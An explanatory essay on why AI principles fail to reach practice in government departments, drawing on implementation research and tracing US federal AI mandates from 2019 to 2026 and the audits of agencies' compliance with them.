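# Why AI principles fail to reach practice across government departments

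## How a principle becomes practice in government, and where it fails

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out suspicious tax returns, sort benefit claims, read medical scans and watch computer networks for intruders. Many have also adopted AI principles, general statements of how officials should use the technology, such as that it should be safe or accountable. These principles don't specify who must do what. People in each department have to work that out, and quite often nobody does, or they produce the paperwork and carry on as before. The implementation gap is the difference between what a policy requires and what the organisations under it do.

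The gap between policy and practice is much older than AI. Implementation research, the study of what happens to a policy after a government adopts it, took shape in the United States in the 1970s. Before then, scholars had mostly assumed that subordinates would carry out whatever their superiors decided. Najam (1995), in *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation*, traces that assumption to a view of administration as a machine that turns policy into results. The American social programmes of the 1960s undermined this view, and political scientists began to study how laws were carried out. They have not produced a theory that predicts much. Najam found a fair amount of agreement about which factors matter but very little about how they combine.

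*The Policy Implementation Process* (Van Meter and Van Horn, 1975) distinguishes a programme's performance, meaning how far the promised services reach people, from its impact on the problem. A department can carry out a policy in full and still change nothing because the policy was a bad idea. With AI, a ministry might run every test that a rule requires and find that the tests measured the wrong thing, a failure that better enforcement would not fix.

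### From a principle to an off switch

Suppose a benefits department uses a model to score claims for likely fraud. Claims above a certain score go to an investigator, and the claimant's payments stop until the investigation ends. The government then adopts the principle that AI must be safe. What has to happen before the claimant notices any difference?

Somebody has to turn the principle into a rule. "Safe" might mean that the model seldom flags honest people, that its mistakes do not fall mainly on one group, that no outsider can tamper with it, or that nobody goes without food while waiting for an appeal. Some of these requirements conflict. A department that tunes the model to flag fewer honest people, for example, will usually miss more fraud. A usable rule chooses among the requirements and adds numbers. It might require that investigators confirm at least half of the flags in any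 month and that no claimant wait longer than ten days for a decision. The government then has an AI safety commitment, which is an undertaking on how it will test, limit, monitor or stop AI that is precise enough for an outsider to identify a breach.

A named official then has to answer for the rule inside the department. Otherwise, the data team tends to think the fraud unit owns the risk, and the fraud unit thinks the supplier does. Naming an official does little, though, if they can only give advice and have no power to control the system's budget or refuse to let it go live.

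That official needs a list of the AI systems in use, which governments call an inventory or a register and often publish. It can be unclear whether the list should include a scoring formula from 2009 with twelve weights, a feature that a software supplier quietly added in last month's update, or a chatbot that investigators use to summarise case files on accounts that the department doesn't pay for and may not know about. Any system left off the list is also left out of the next step.

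Many governments test AI systems with an impact assessment, a structured review of the harm a system could do, which officials complete before or during its use. To assess a model that flags claims for possible fraud, they would need records of past flags, staff who can interpret them, and a contract that lets the department examine the supplier's model. They would also need to repeat the assessment, because claimants and fraudsters' habits change.

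Finally, somebody must be able to stop the system, which can be difficult once the department relies on it. Suppose investigators confirm only three flags in ten, so the official should switch the model off. By then the department may have moved the people who used to read claims by hand to other work, the contract may charge for the full year even if nobody uses the product, and the minister may have promised the savings to the treasury. An official who recognises the breach can still delay for six months.

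The political scientist Herbert Kaufman gave three reasons why subordinates fail to do what their superiors want: they don't know what it is, they can't do it, or they refuse. According to Najam, Van Meter and Van Horn relabelled these as problems of communication, capacity and the implementer's disposition. All three appear in the fraud example, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Clearer guidance helps a department that has misread the rule but not one that has no testers, and it may increase resistance in a department that understands the rule and dislikes it.

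There is also a case for working backwards through the chain. Richard Elmore, a specialist in education policy, called the usual method forward mapping. It starts with the intention at the top and specifies what each level below must do, through funding formulas, formal structures and regulations. His alternative, backward mapping, starts where somebody's behaviour has to change. For the fraud model, that means asking what the official who would switch it off lacks. That official probably needs evidence in a form that a minister would accept, authority over the contract, and investigators who can take the work back. A central office that starts from the principle may spend a year on definitions before it addresses any of these needs.

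### Who has to agree, and why departments have their own frameworks

A central body, such as a budget office, a treasury board or a digital service, usually writes the rules for other departments. The departments own the systems, employ the people who use them and answer to their own ministers. Regulators police a field, such as medicines, or a right, such as the protection of personal data, and may have authority over departments, private firms or both. Auditors later compare what departments did with what they should have done, and in many countries report to the legislature. Suppliers, courts and public-sector unions can also slow the process.

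Departments usually have rules of their own before a central AI rule arrives. A health ministry already works under laws on medical devices and patient confidentiality. A tax authority may have a secrecy statute that forbids it to show its data to the central body. Armed forces have their own procedures for testing weapons. Legislatures fund departments for particular purposes, and a central rule often comes without funding, so a department has to take the money for compliance from work it cares about more. Most departments also had frameworks for cybersecurity, privacy and project risk before anyone wrote an AI principle, and their staff reasonably try to fit AI into forms they already know.

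Some of this is inertia. Van Meter and Van Horn cite Kaufman, who attributes organisations' resistance to change to limited resources, sunk costs, the psychological strain of change, and official and unofficial constraints that build up over time. But some of it reflects local expertise. A radiologist's idea of a safe system has little in common with a fraud investigator's, and a central body that overrode every local framework would lose expertise it could not replace.

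The people in government who adopt a principle are different from those who must carry it out. Najam makes this point against scholars of international treaties, who tend to treat a state as a single actor. The policy analyst Paul Berman compared the process to a Russian doll, with one act of implementation inside another. The central body has to get its policy into the departments, each department has to devise its own policy in response, and then an agency or regional office has to devise its own response to the department's policy.

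A coordination model is the way a centre tries to align departments under these conditions. The main ones are:

- Order: the central body issues a binding instruction. It needs legal authority over the departments, and some consequence for those that disobey.
- Required disclosure: departments must report or publish what they do, for instance in a register of AI systems, and keep most of the choice about what to do. The pressure comes from whoever reads the disclosure.
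- A council of peers: officials from the departments meet, share methods and agree on common standards. Nobody in the room can overrule anybody else.
- Control of money and purchasing: the centre releases a budget, or approves a contract, only if the department meets a condition.
- External audit: a body outside the department's chain of command checks its conduct against a standard and reports the result.

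Van Meter and Van Horn borrow the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's account of power, which shows what these models rely on. Etzioni thought that organisations secure compliance through coercive power (the threat of punishment), remunerative power (material reward) or normative power (praise, standing, a shared sense of purpose), and that the right kind depends on how members feel about the organisation. Alienated members respond to coercion, those who weigh gains and losses respond to money, and committed members respond to symbols. Control of money is remunerative, a council relies on normative power, and an order ultimately relies on coercion. Disclosure and audit fit less well because they produce information, which has force only if a legislature, a court, a newspaper or the central body itself acts on it.

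### Oakland: thirty decisions, seventy clearances

Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1984; first edition 1973), the study that started the field of implementation research, followed a federal employment programme in Oakland, California. It came out of the Oakland Project, a larger Berkeley effort that *The Oakland Project and Its Legacy* counts among the most ambitious attempts of its time to observe the politics of implementation first-hand.

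The US Economic Development Administration (EDA), a federal agency created in 1965, spent most of its money on public works in depressed areas. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) summarises its plan for the city, which was to pay for a hangar and a terminal and lease the terminal to a private company that would expand and hire minority workers. Congress had provided the money, local leaders seemed to support the plan, and there was little open conflict. After several years, almost nothing had happened on the ground.

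Pressman and Wildavsky found that the causes "were of a prosaic and everyday character", with no villain responsible. People had to reach agreements and then keep them, and a great many people had to approve things, which Pressman and Wildavsky called the complexity of joint action. The programme had to pass 30 decision points, where it could go no further without agreement. Most of these needed the consent of more than one participant, so there were 70 clearance points, each requiring a separate actor's agreement.

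If each participant agrees with probability *p*, independently of the others, a programme with *n* clearance points gets through with probability *p* to the power *n*. With 99% agreement, a programme with 70 clearance points has about a 49% chance of success. At 95% agreement the chance falls to about 3%, and at 90% to about 0.06%. With 90% agreement, the chance of success is below 50% after only seven clearances. For a 90% chance of getting through all 70, each participant would need to agree about 99.85% of the time.

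The same calculation applies to the AI rule, illustrated here with invented but modest numbers. If each of the five steps (rule, official, list, test, off switch) needs three people in a department to agree, the department has 15 clearance points. With a 95% chance of agreement at each point, it has about a 46% chance of completing all five steps. In a government of 20 departments, about nine will succeed on average, and the chance that all 20 do is about one in five million. A commitment that covers the whole state is much harder to meet than a good average, and a central body that reports only the average can easily miss how far the state is from meeting it.

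The Oakland evidence is disputed. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, puts the spending at more than $26 million on 53 projects by the end of 1972. He repeats the book's diagnosis that the programme had too many agencies, too many aims for its limited means, and a task force of young EDA staff whose urgency the Washington office did not seem to share. The book made an exception for one small project, a health centre in West Oakland. Oakland's mayor, John Reading, disputed the whole verdict in a letter to the *New York Times*, citing the port's report that its new terminal and industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them for minority workers. Miernyk could not settle the matter because the official labour figures, which showed unemployment rising from 5.0% in 1965 to 5.7% in 1972, covered five counties together.

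Miernyk also points to a different explanation. Many of Oakland's unemployed young people had left school without basic skills, so new job openings could only have been part of a remedy, and the EDA had picked a place where the programme was unlikely to succeed. If that is right, a faster programme might have disappointed too, and some of the problems Pressman and Wildavsky blamed on clearances came from a weak theory of how to create jobs. O'Toole also criticises their claim to have had no predecessors, which ignored a good deal of earlier work in public administration.

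### What happens if a refusal is not final

The model implies that hardly any federal programme should work, yet many do. In 1982 Elinor Bowen kept the probability theory but changed the assumptions. Pressman and Wildavsky had treated each clearance as a single attempt, but in practice an official who is refused can ask again a few months later.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 90% per attempt, the chance of passing a clearance point is 99% with two attempts and 99.9% with three. The chance of passing all 70 points is 0.06% with one attempt at each and about 93% with up to three.

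| Chance of agreement per attempt | One attempt per point | Up to two | Up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 99.3% | 99.99% |
| 95% | 3% | 84% | 99% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 49% | 93% |
| 80% | 0.00002% | 6% | 57% |

*Chance that a programme passes all 70 clearance points.*

Bowen drew several tactics from the mathematics besides persistence. One was to package clearances, so that participants say yes or no to a bundle. If officials could fold 70 points into seven bundles, each with a 90% chance, the overall chance would be 48%, but anyone who refused a bundle would block ten points at once. Another was to create a bandwagon by getting easy or prestigious agreements early, so that later participants are drawn to follow. If the first ten points stood at 90% and the remaining sixty rose to 99.5% as a result, the programme would have a chance of about 26%, still poor but some 400 times better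 than before. Bowen also suggested shrinking the policy. Cutting the points from 70 to 20 gives a 12% chance at the same rate of agreement. A central body does something similar when it applies its AI rule only to the most dangerous systems in the first year.

Both sides assume independence, but in different places. Pressman and Wildavsky assume that one participant's answer has no bearing on another's. Bowen's bandwagons drop that assumption, which raises the programme's chance of success, to 90% in the extreme case where all 70 participants move together. But the arithmetic of retrying assumes that an official who has refused once is as likely as any other to agree the next time. If nine officials in ten always agree and one in ten never will, the programme's chance stays at 0.06% however many times they are asked. If half of the refusals are firm and half are accidents of timing, unlimited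 retries raise the chance of agreement at each point to 95% and the programme's chance to about 3%.

Which side of the dispute is right therefore depends on the kind of refusals a programme meets. A department that ignored an email will probably answer the next one, but a tax authority whose statute forbids it to share data will keep refusing until the law changes. Repeated attempts also take time. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, 70 clearances need about 78 attempts on average. At two weeks per attempt, one after another, the programme takes three years. That would only make a terminal late, but an AI system may well have moved on two versions by then.

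In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) found no empirical basis for the model's probabilities, so the 99% and 90% figures are only illustrations. Alexander also concluded that the model fits only one special case of implementation, and that successful programmes may require organisations to depend on each other, which Pressman and Wildavsky had seen mostly as a risk. The model is still useful for counting how many separate agreements a rule needs and identifying which likely refusals a second request would not change.

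### Vague goals and contested goals

Counting clearances assumes that everyone knows what they are agreeing to. With AI principles they often don't, which makes a long-running argument among implementation scholars relevant. Top-down scholars start with the central decision and ask how far officials and the people it was aimed at complied with it, while bottom-up scholars start with the people who deliver the service and ask what they do and why. Najam calls this the main division in the field and reports a growing view that each side is right about some cases.

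Richard Matland's 1995 paper *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* proposes that how a policy is implemented depends on its ambiguity and the conflict around it. Ambiguity may concern the policy's goal or the means of reaching it. Conflict arises when the organisations involved care about the policy and want incompatible things from it. Each can be low or high, which gives four types of implementation.

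Where ambiguity and conflict are both low, Matland calls implementation administrative. People know the goal and the method, a central authority has the information and sanctions it needs, and results are much the same everywhere. The top-down model works in these cases, and a requirement that staff renew their passwords might be an example. Where the goal is clear but contested, implementation is political. The outcome depends on who has the power to impose compliance or the resources to buy it, though the clear goal makes compliance fairly easy to monitor.

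When a goal is vague and there is little opposition, implementation is experimental, and results differ from site to site depending on who happens to be involved. Local enthusiasts can reshape the policy into their own version, while elsewhere it may lose priority until people forget it. Monitoring for compliance has little point. The remaining type, symbolic implementation, occurs when people fight over a vague goal because its words carry symbolic weight. The strongest local coalition determines the outcome at each site, and the vagueness makes implementation hard to monitor.

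American school desegregation shows how a vague instruction can allow delay when a goal is contested. The Supreme Court ordered the integration of schools "with all deliberate speed" and left the states to carry it out. Southern states used the vague phrase to justify delay, and many did not integrate on a substantial scale until the late 1960s, after further rulings that addressed how to integrate rather than whether to.

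"AI must be safe" starts out as what Matland's model calls experimental implementation, because the principle is highly ambiguous and nobody opposes safety. The model would predict roughly that a few keen departments develop good practices of their own, a larger number do very little, and the central body can't tell which is which because it has no standard to check against. The obvious remedy is to make the principle precise, but that creates conflict. If the rule is that a department must switch off any fraud model whose flags investigators confirm less than half the time, the fraud unit has something to lose and objects. This is political implementation, in which the central body needs money or authority that it may never have had to use before. If it loses its nerve halfway and publishes the rule without the thresholds, it still faces the conflict, and the rule is still vague.

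The vagueness was useful because departments that would have fought over a threshold could all sign a principle, and a government that insisted on precision from the start might have had nothing to announce. But it also makes wide agreement on a principle poor evidence of how departments will behave when somebody turns it into a rule.

Real programmes also combine central instruction with local invention, which makes them harder to classify. *Ambiguity and conflict in policy implementation* applies Matland's model to the New Care Models vanguards, a health programme in England where the difficulty was balancing locally developed approaches with centrally chosen solutions and getting their order right. AI rules raise the same question of whether local experiments or central decisions should come first. If the centre lets departments experiment for a year, it may learn which thresholds make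 sense, but it may also find twenty incompatible frameworks, each with people who want to keep it.

### The people at the counter

Michael Lipsky, a political scientist, moved the argument from offices dealing with other offices to the people whom the public meets: police officers, teachers and welfare workers. In a 1980 account of "street-level bureaucracy", Lipsky argued that these workers make policy, whatever their job descriptions. They have more cases than they have time for, deal with clients who did not choose to be there, and must appear to meet targets they cannot fully meet. So they ration, simplify and decide whom to believe, and for their clients, those decisions add up to the government's policy.

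The investigator who receives the model's flags in the benefits department has this sort of discretion. Even if a rule requires a person to review every flag, an investigator with eighty flags a day and a target for closed cases will probably approve most of them after a glance at the score, and one who distrusts the software may ignore it altogether. In both cases, the system in use differs from the one the central body thinks it has approved. The analyst who sets the score at which a claim goes to investigation is a newer kind of front-line official, who never meets a claimant but decides more cases in an afternoon than an investigator does in a year.

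Van Meter and Van Horn cite the sociologist David Mechanic, who found that people in junior positions gain influence well beyond their rank by controlling information, equipment and access to other people. Hospital attendants and factory maintenance crews were the classic examples. A data team is in much the same position when it alone understands why the fraud model behaves as it does.

Scholars disagree about whether this is a problem. Some bottom-up writers thought discretion desirable because policies need reinventing to fit local needs. Stephen Linder and B. Guy Peters replied that these writers had turned a fact into a recommendation. They granted that street-level workers shape results, but argued that letting them define the goals gives up on elected government. Their reply is convincing where the goal is a safety limit. An investigator should not be free to decide that wrongly stopping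 an honest person's payments doesn't matter. But Elmore argued that tighter control also does harm, because "compliance with orders and procedures displaces competence". Investigators who must justify every override in writing will soon stop overriding, which removes the safeguard of human review.

### Complying on paper

Elmore's worry leads to symbolic compliance, the failure that is hardest to see from the centre. A department produces the required documents or titles without changing the behaviour they exist to govern. In a definition that Najam collects from the political scientist Erwin Hargrove, implementation includes both formal compliance with a law and organisational routines consistent with that compliance. Symbolic compliance is the formal part without the routines. It can occur under any of Matland's four types, including the orderly administrative one.

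AI principles usually fail to reach practice without anyone deciding to cheat. Suppose a central body tells 40 departments to assess every AI system by the end of the year. Its team of six cannot watch 40 departments at work, so it counts completed assessments. The benefits department uses a fraud model every day and has one analyst to assess it by the deadline. The analyst copies the supplier's description into the form and marks the risk as moderate, because "high" would trigger a review that nobody has time for. A director signs the form in a batch of thirty, and the central body records another completed assessment. Everyone has done more or less what the instruction required, but the investigators use the model exactly as they did before.

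This outcome is likely because the rule is vague enough for a thin document to satisfy it, the centre can check documents much more easily than conduct, and any penalty is for a missing document. Penalising late forms would only make departments submit them sooner. Requirements to appoint people can be met just as superficially. A department that must appoint a responsible AI official can meet the deadline by giving the title to someone who already has a full-time job, has no staff and has no power to stop anything.

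Compliance on paper can still have some value. A register entry gives a journalist or an auditor somewhere to start, and an official appointed in name only sometimes gets a budget after the first scandal. Writing a thin assessment this year may teach a department to write a proper one next year. It is hard to tell from central government's figures whether this happens, because departments that improve and departments that don't both report that they have complied. The number of systems a department changed, delayed or withdrew after assessing them is more informative. Zero out of several hundred looks suspicious, although a department that drops its worst ideas before assessing them would also report zero. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to run the model on last month's claims or spend a week sitting with the investigators.

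## United States, 2019 to 2022: three mandates and their implementation

Between February 2019 and December 2020, the US government adopted three AI mandates for its own agencies: two executive orders, which are presidential instructions to the executive branch, and a statute. They contained a set of AI principles and about 45 specific duties, which a Stanford team later checked one by one. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, issued new working rules in 2024 and replaced them in 2025, so the Stanford findings don't describe what agencies must do now.

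### What each instrument required

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) was mainly about keeping the United States ahead in AI research. For example, it required agencies that funded research to give AI priority in their budgets. One duty concerned the regulation of private companies. OMB had 180 days to advise agencies on regulating AI in the industries they oversee, and each "implementing agency" with regulatory powers then had another 180 days to review those powers and submit a plan. The order left the choice of implementing agencies to the co-chairs of an interagency committee on AI.

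Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, set out nine principles for the government's own use of AI (Federal Register, 2020). Agencies' AI must be lawful; purposeful and performance-driven; accurate, reliable and effective; safe, secure and resilient; understandable; responsible and traceable; regularly monitored; transparent; and accountable. Under the monitoring principle, agencies must regularly test their applications, and there "should" be a way to deactivate any whose results are inconsistent with their intended use.

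The order also set deadlines. Each agency had 30 days to name a responsible official, and the Chief Information Officers Council (CIO Council), which brings together the agencies' heads of IT, had 60 days to design an inventory. Agencies then had 180 days to list their uses of AI, and another 120 days to publish the list and write plans to bring each application into line with the order or retire it. They had 180 more days to carry out the plans. On this schedule, agencies would have fixed or retired the last noncompliant system by the end of May 2022. But agencies only had to "strive" to carry out their plans, "subject to existing resource levels", and the order included no new money and no penalty. It exempted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, independent regulators, AI research and AI inside common commercial products.

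Congress passed the *AI in Government Act of 2020* in the same month. OMB had 270 days to tell agencies how to buy and use AI, including how to deal with discriminatory bias. Agencies then had 180 days to publish either a plan or a written statement that they did not use AI and did not expect to. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal employment rules, had 18 months to create or update a job category for AI work and forecast how many AI staff each agency would need. The Act also created a five-year AI Center of Excellence at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing.

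### Forty-five requirements and twelve confirmations

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, listed every instruction in the three texts that a federal body "shall" do something. They excluded one whose deadline had not yet passed, leaving 45. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that the responsible body had acted. They counted late work as done and generally gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where a duty was vague.

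Their main finding is that they could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of the requirements. The tallies in their appendix come to 12 of 45, or 27% (the main text gives 11). These were nine of 23 in the leadership order, two of 16 in the order with the nine principles, and one of six in the Act. Agencies had missed seven requirements, and the team found too little public evidence to judge the other 26.

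The team could confirm that agencies had implemented seven of the 26 requirements with a deadline and five of the 19 without one, which is almost the same share. But all seven confirmed failures involved requirements with a deadline. This is partly a result of the coding rules, which reflect how hard it is for anyone outside an agency to show that it failed to "consider" or "pursue" something.

| Duty | Responsible body | Due | Position in late 2022 |
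|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on regulating AI | OMB | August 2019 | Issued 15 months late |
| Plans for regulating AI | Agencies with regulatory powers | May 2021 | 5 of about 41 public |
| Design of the inventory | CIO Council | February 2021 | Ready in autumn 2021 |
| Inventories of AI uses | Most civilian agencies | March 2022 | Missing at 47% to 78%, depending on the group |
| Roadmap of future guidance | OMB | June 2021 | Missing |
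| Memorandum on buying and using AI | OMB | September 2021 | Missing |
| Job category for AI work | OPM | June 2022 | Missing |

*Main dated duties under the two orders and the Act.*

The team looked for plans and inventories as a member of the public might, at the required web address, through a search engine, on the agency's own site and on the government's AI website. Of 41 agencies probably required to publish a plan, 36 (88%) had not done so 18 months after the deadline, including the Department of Transportation, which oversees aviation and car safety. The Department of Energy published a plan with "None" in every section, while the Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI and four regulatory actions it intended to take. A simple count treats both as published plans, so it can hide symbolic compliance.

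The share of agencies without an inventory depends on which agencies should have had one. The team found none for 168 of 220 agencies and sub-agencies (76%), but many of these are tiny and may not use AI at all. Among bodies with more than 400 employees, 62% had none. The strongest evidence comes from the 49 bodies that an earlier study had already found using or considering AI, of which 23 (47%) had no published inventory.

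The published inventories had odd gaps. Customs and Border Protection had put out six privacy assessments and a website about its facial recognition system for travellers, yet its parent department's inventory omitted the system. The Department of Housing and Urban Development declared that it had no relevant uses, although the earlier study had found some.

### What a public search could not see

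The Stanford search would have missed any plan that an agency sent to OMB without posting it. The lists of 41 and 220 agencies were also the team's own estimates, because no official list existed. The count gives every requirement equal weight, so a notice asking for public comments counts as much as government-wide guidance.

A published inventory shows that an agency listed its systems, but not whether those systems are safe. The nine principles would have affected particular systems through agencies' plans to fix or retire them, but the team could not tell from public sources whether agencies had written those plans.

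The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could ask the agencies directly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2023, covers 23 of the largest civilian agencies. Twenty reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, of which about 200 were already in operation, and three reported none. All 23 answered, which suggests that much of the gap the Stanford team found among large departments came from agencies publishing late or not at all.

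Only five of the 20 inventories had comprehensive information on every use. The other 15 had missing or inaccurate data. Some did not indicate whether a system was planned or already running, and two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. Ten of the 23 agencies had met all the requirements specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. GAO also told ten agencies, including Homeland Security and the Treasury, to write or finish their plans for fixing or retiring systems, so three years after the order these agencies had no complete plan for applying its principles to the AI they were using.

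### Weak capacity, vague mandates or low priority

Lawrence and colleagues give two main causes. The first is that agencies lacked technical staff and committed leaders. The paper cites an estimate that under 2% of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020, against 60% into industry. The second is that the mandates were vague. Neither the orders nor the later guidance made clear which agencies had to comply, whether a sub-agency should report separately from its department, or whether an agency without AI had to say so.

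Vagueness about which agencies had to write a plan best explains why some plans are missing. The team asked a member of the interagency committee which agencies the committee had designated and got no answer. A year later, GAO found that the White House science office had still not told agencies whether they had to write a plan, and the office rejected GAO's recommendation that it do so. An agency could therefore have been unaware that it had to write one. A broad definition of AI probably also explains some of the unevenness in the inventories. The weather and oceans agency listed 36 uses, while most other parts of the Commerce Department listed a handful or none.

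Vagueness cannot explain the delays in implementing the Act. The statute named the responsible offices, listed what the memorandum had to contain and set dates. Under Matland's model, a statute this specific should have led to administrative implementation, the easy kind. Yet OMB and OPM missed every date. OMB issued the memorandum in March 2024, two and a half years late, and agencies could not write their plans for following it until then.

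The evidence for weak capacity is less direct. The study included 22 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, a 1990 law that gave OMB more authority over agency finances. Of these, 17 had published an inventory or a statement that they had no uses. Only 17 of all 78 parent agencies had done so, so practically every inventory came from this group. These agencies have more staff, but they also deal with OMB the most. The Postal Service, one of the country's largest employers, is outside the group and had published nothing, although the earlier study had found it using or considering AI.

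Later events also suggest that lack of capacity was not the main cause, because the pressure on agencies changed more than their capacity did. The Stanford team released an early version of its findings in December 2022, and by July 2023 eight agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Transportation, had posted an inventory or an explanation. They probably could not have hired many specialists in that time. Congress also put the inventory duty into law in December 2022, as recorded in a note in Title 40 of the U.S. Code, so the effect of bad publicity is hard to separate from that of the statute.

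That points to a third explanation, priority, which Lawrence and colleagues raise without settling. Agencies may put less effort into an order if they expect it not to last. OMB issued its guidance on regulating AI, which set the deadline for agencies' plans, two weeks after the 2020 election. Trump signed the order with the nine principles a month after losing that election. Agencies' duties under both documents fell due during the Biden administration.

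Some of the same central offices did much better with other orders. GAO found that the responsible offices had fully implemented all 13 of the requirements it examined from President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which were due by the end of March 2024. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that 49 of 55 leadership and oversight requirements in a 2021 order were complete. The 13 are a favourable sample, because GAO chose them partly for their clear deliverables, but the Act's duties were just as clear and were not met. The most likely reason for the difference is that Biden was still in office, and still wanted the results, when the work was due.

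The failures may also have little to do with AI. Under a 2018 law on government websites and digital services, the 24 largest agencies filed 84 of the 120 annual reports they owed between 2019 and 2023, according to Nextgov's *Agencies have struggled to meet IDEA Act requirements, watchdog finds* (2024). That 70% is close to the 77% of large agencies that had responded to the inventory duty by late 2022. The two measures aren't quite alike, but they suggest that agencies respond to reporting duties with no penalty at roughly this rate, whatever the subject.

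If low priority was the main problem, more money for specialists would have helped agencies write accurate inventories, but it would not have produced OMB's memorandum or the list of agencies required to submit plans. Capacity probably matters more later, when agencies have to test systems rather than list them. Few agencies had publicly shown that they had reached that stage.

### What became of the auditor's recommendations

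GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and by July 2025 agencies had implemented four, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). OPM implemented two, both about using staff rotation programmes to spread AI expertise. The Department of Transportation implemented the third when it finally submitted its plan for regulating AI. The fourth was for OMB's overdue roadmap, which OMB never had to write because GAO accepted Biden's 2023 order, with its own list of actions and deadlines, as a substitute. The four included none of the 15 recommendations to correct inventories and none of the ten about fixing or retiring systems.

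GAO cannot compel agencies to act, and its recommendations usually take years to have an effect. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that agencies across the government implement 77% of them within about five years, and OMB implements 50%. AI rules changed much faster. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and OMB replaced its 2024 memorandum that April. The State Department and the Treasury had told GAO that they would correct their inventories to match OMB's next instructions, so the requirement had often changed by the time an agency was ready to comply.

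GAO still listed both Trump orders and the Act as sources of current requirements in July 2025, and the statutory duty to keep an inventory runs for five years from early 2023. But OMB's later memoranda now set the detailed rules that agencies follow.

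## United States, 2024 to 2026: comply by a deadline or stop using the system

The mandates of 2019 to 2022 mostly required agencies to list their AI systems and write plans for them. On 28 March 2024 OMB issued its overdue memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-24-10. It required agencies to put specified safeguards around their riskiest systems by a fixed date, and to stop using any such system that still lacked them. These requirements are precise enough to come close to an AI safety commitment.

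OMB first proposed a deadline of 1 August 2024, then moved it to 1 December after commenters objected that agencies needed longer. In April 2025, after the administration changed, M-25-21, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), replaced M-24-10. Russell Vought, President Trump's budget director, presented the new memorandum as a way to cut bureaucracy, but it kept the officers, plans, inventories, most of the safeguards and the duty to stop using systems that did not comply. It gave agencies another year, until 3 April 2026.

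### What the rule requires, and the ways around it

Each agency must have a chief AI officer, who keeps the inventory of AI systems, runs the process for deciding which of them are risky, and advises the head of the agency. The officer may also hold another senior post. In the 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act, which include the main departments, the officer is also vice-chair of an internal board that the deputy secretary leads. The officers of these 24 agencies sit on a council that OMB chairs. One of the council's tasks is to advance the nine principles in the 2020 order.

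Every agency must also publish the compliance plan or statement of no use that the 2020 Act called for, and repeat this every two years until 2036. Most must publish an inventory every year. Defence and intelligence agencies have their own exemptions.

The safeguards, or minimum practices, apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. The memorandum lists 15 categories that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and detecting benefit fraud.

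Suppose a federal agency ran the benefits department's fraud model. Before using it, the agency would have to test it under realistic conditions, by sending it sample cases and studying the answers if the supplier kept the model secret. It would also have to complete an impact assessment covering the model's purpose, data, cost and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer inside the agency who had not helped to build the model would add comments, and a named person would sign to accept the risk. Once the model was running, the agency would have to monitor it, train the investigators who use it, and invite public feedback. It would need a fail-safe where practicable, and claimants would need access to a prompt human review and an appeal. M-24-10 had also required agencies, where practicable, to let people choose a human decision instead and to notify those the AI had adversely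 affected, but the minimum practices in the 2025 version include neither duty.

If any minimum practice is missing, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI unless it uses one of three options for keeping the system running.

| Route | What the agency has to do | What OMB learns |
|---|---|---|
| Waive a safeguard | The chief AI officer writes a risk assessment for that system and renews the waiver every year | The reasons and evidence, within 30 days |
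| Decide that the system is not high-impact | An official writes down why and notifies the chief AI officer | The decision, if OMB asks for it |
| Run the system as a pilot | The chief AI officer certifies a test of limited scale and duration, with safeguards where practicable | The system's status in the yearly inventory |

*Ways to keep using a system that lacks a minimum practice.*

Agencies can waive a safeguard only if it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. They are supposed to publish a summary and justification of each waiver, and of each decision that a system is not high-impact despite being in a category presumed to be. A waiver still takes the most work of the three options, so an agency short of time has a reason to consider the other two first.

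### OMB's authority to order a stop

At least one person who commented on the draft of M-24-10 doubted that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) could tell the Justice Department to switch off a computer system. OMB answered in its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), which gives three sources of authority. The AI in Government Act of 2020 directs OMB to send agencies a memorandum about their use of AI. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 lets OMB's director address any other concern relevant to "appropriate use" and the protection of privacy and government data. Older law allows OMB to set binding policy on how agencies manage information technology.

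The language OMB cites does not mention stopping a system, so the duty to stop depends on a catch-all clause and a broad general power. That is probably enough within the executive branch, where agencies and OMB answer to the same president. But according to Vought, the 2025 memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant whose payments stopped because of an untested fraud model could not sue under it, though other laws might help.

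Commenters also asked OMB to make budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB controls agencies' budget requests, which gives it what Etzioni calls remunerative power, and few other central bodies have as much. OMB declined to commit to this in advance, partly because the statutes did not specify such a penalty. The 2025 memorandum does not include one either. An agency that ignores the deadline therefore risks OMB's disapproval if OMB finds out, and how much that matters depends on who runs OMB.

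### Officers and plans

The easy requirements of M-24-10 came due first, and agencies mostly met them. In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) searched the public record of 266 agencies up to 20 October 2024. Of the 35 largest agencies, 33 had publicly named a chief AI officer and 30 (86%) had published a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI, compared with 12% for the plans that agencies owed under the 2019 order.

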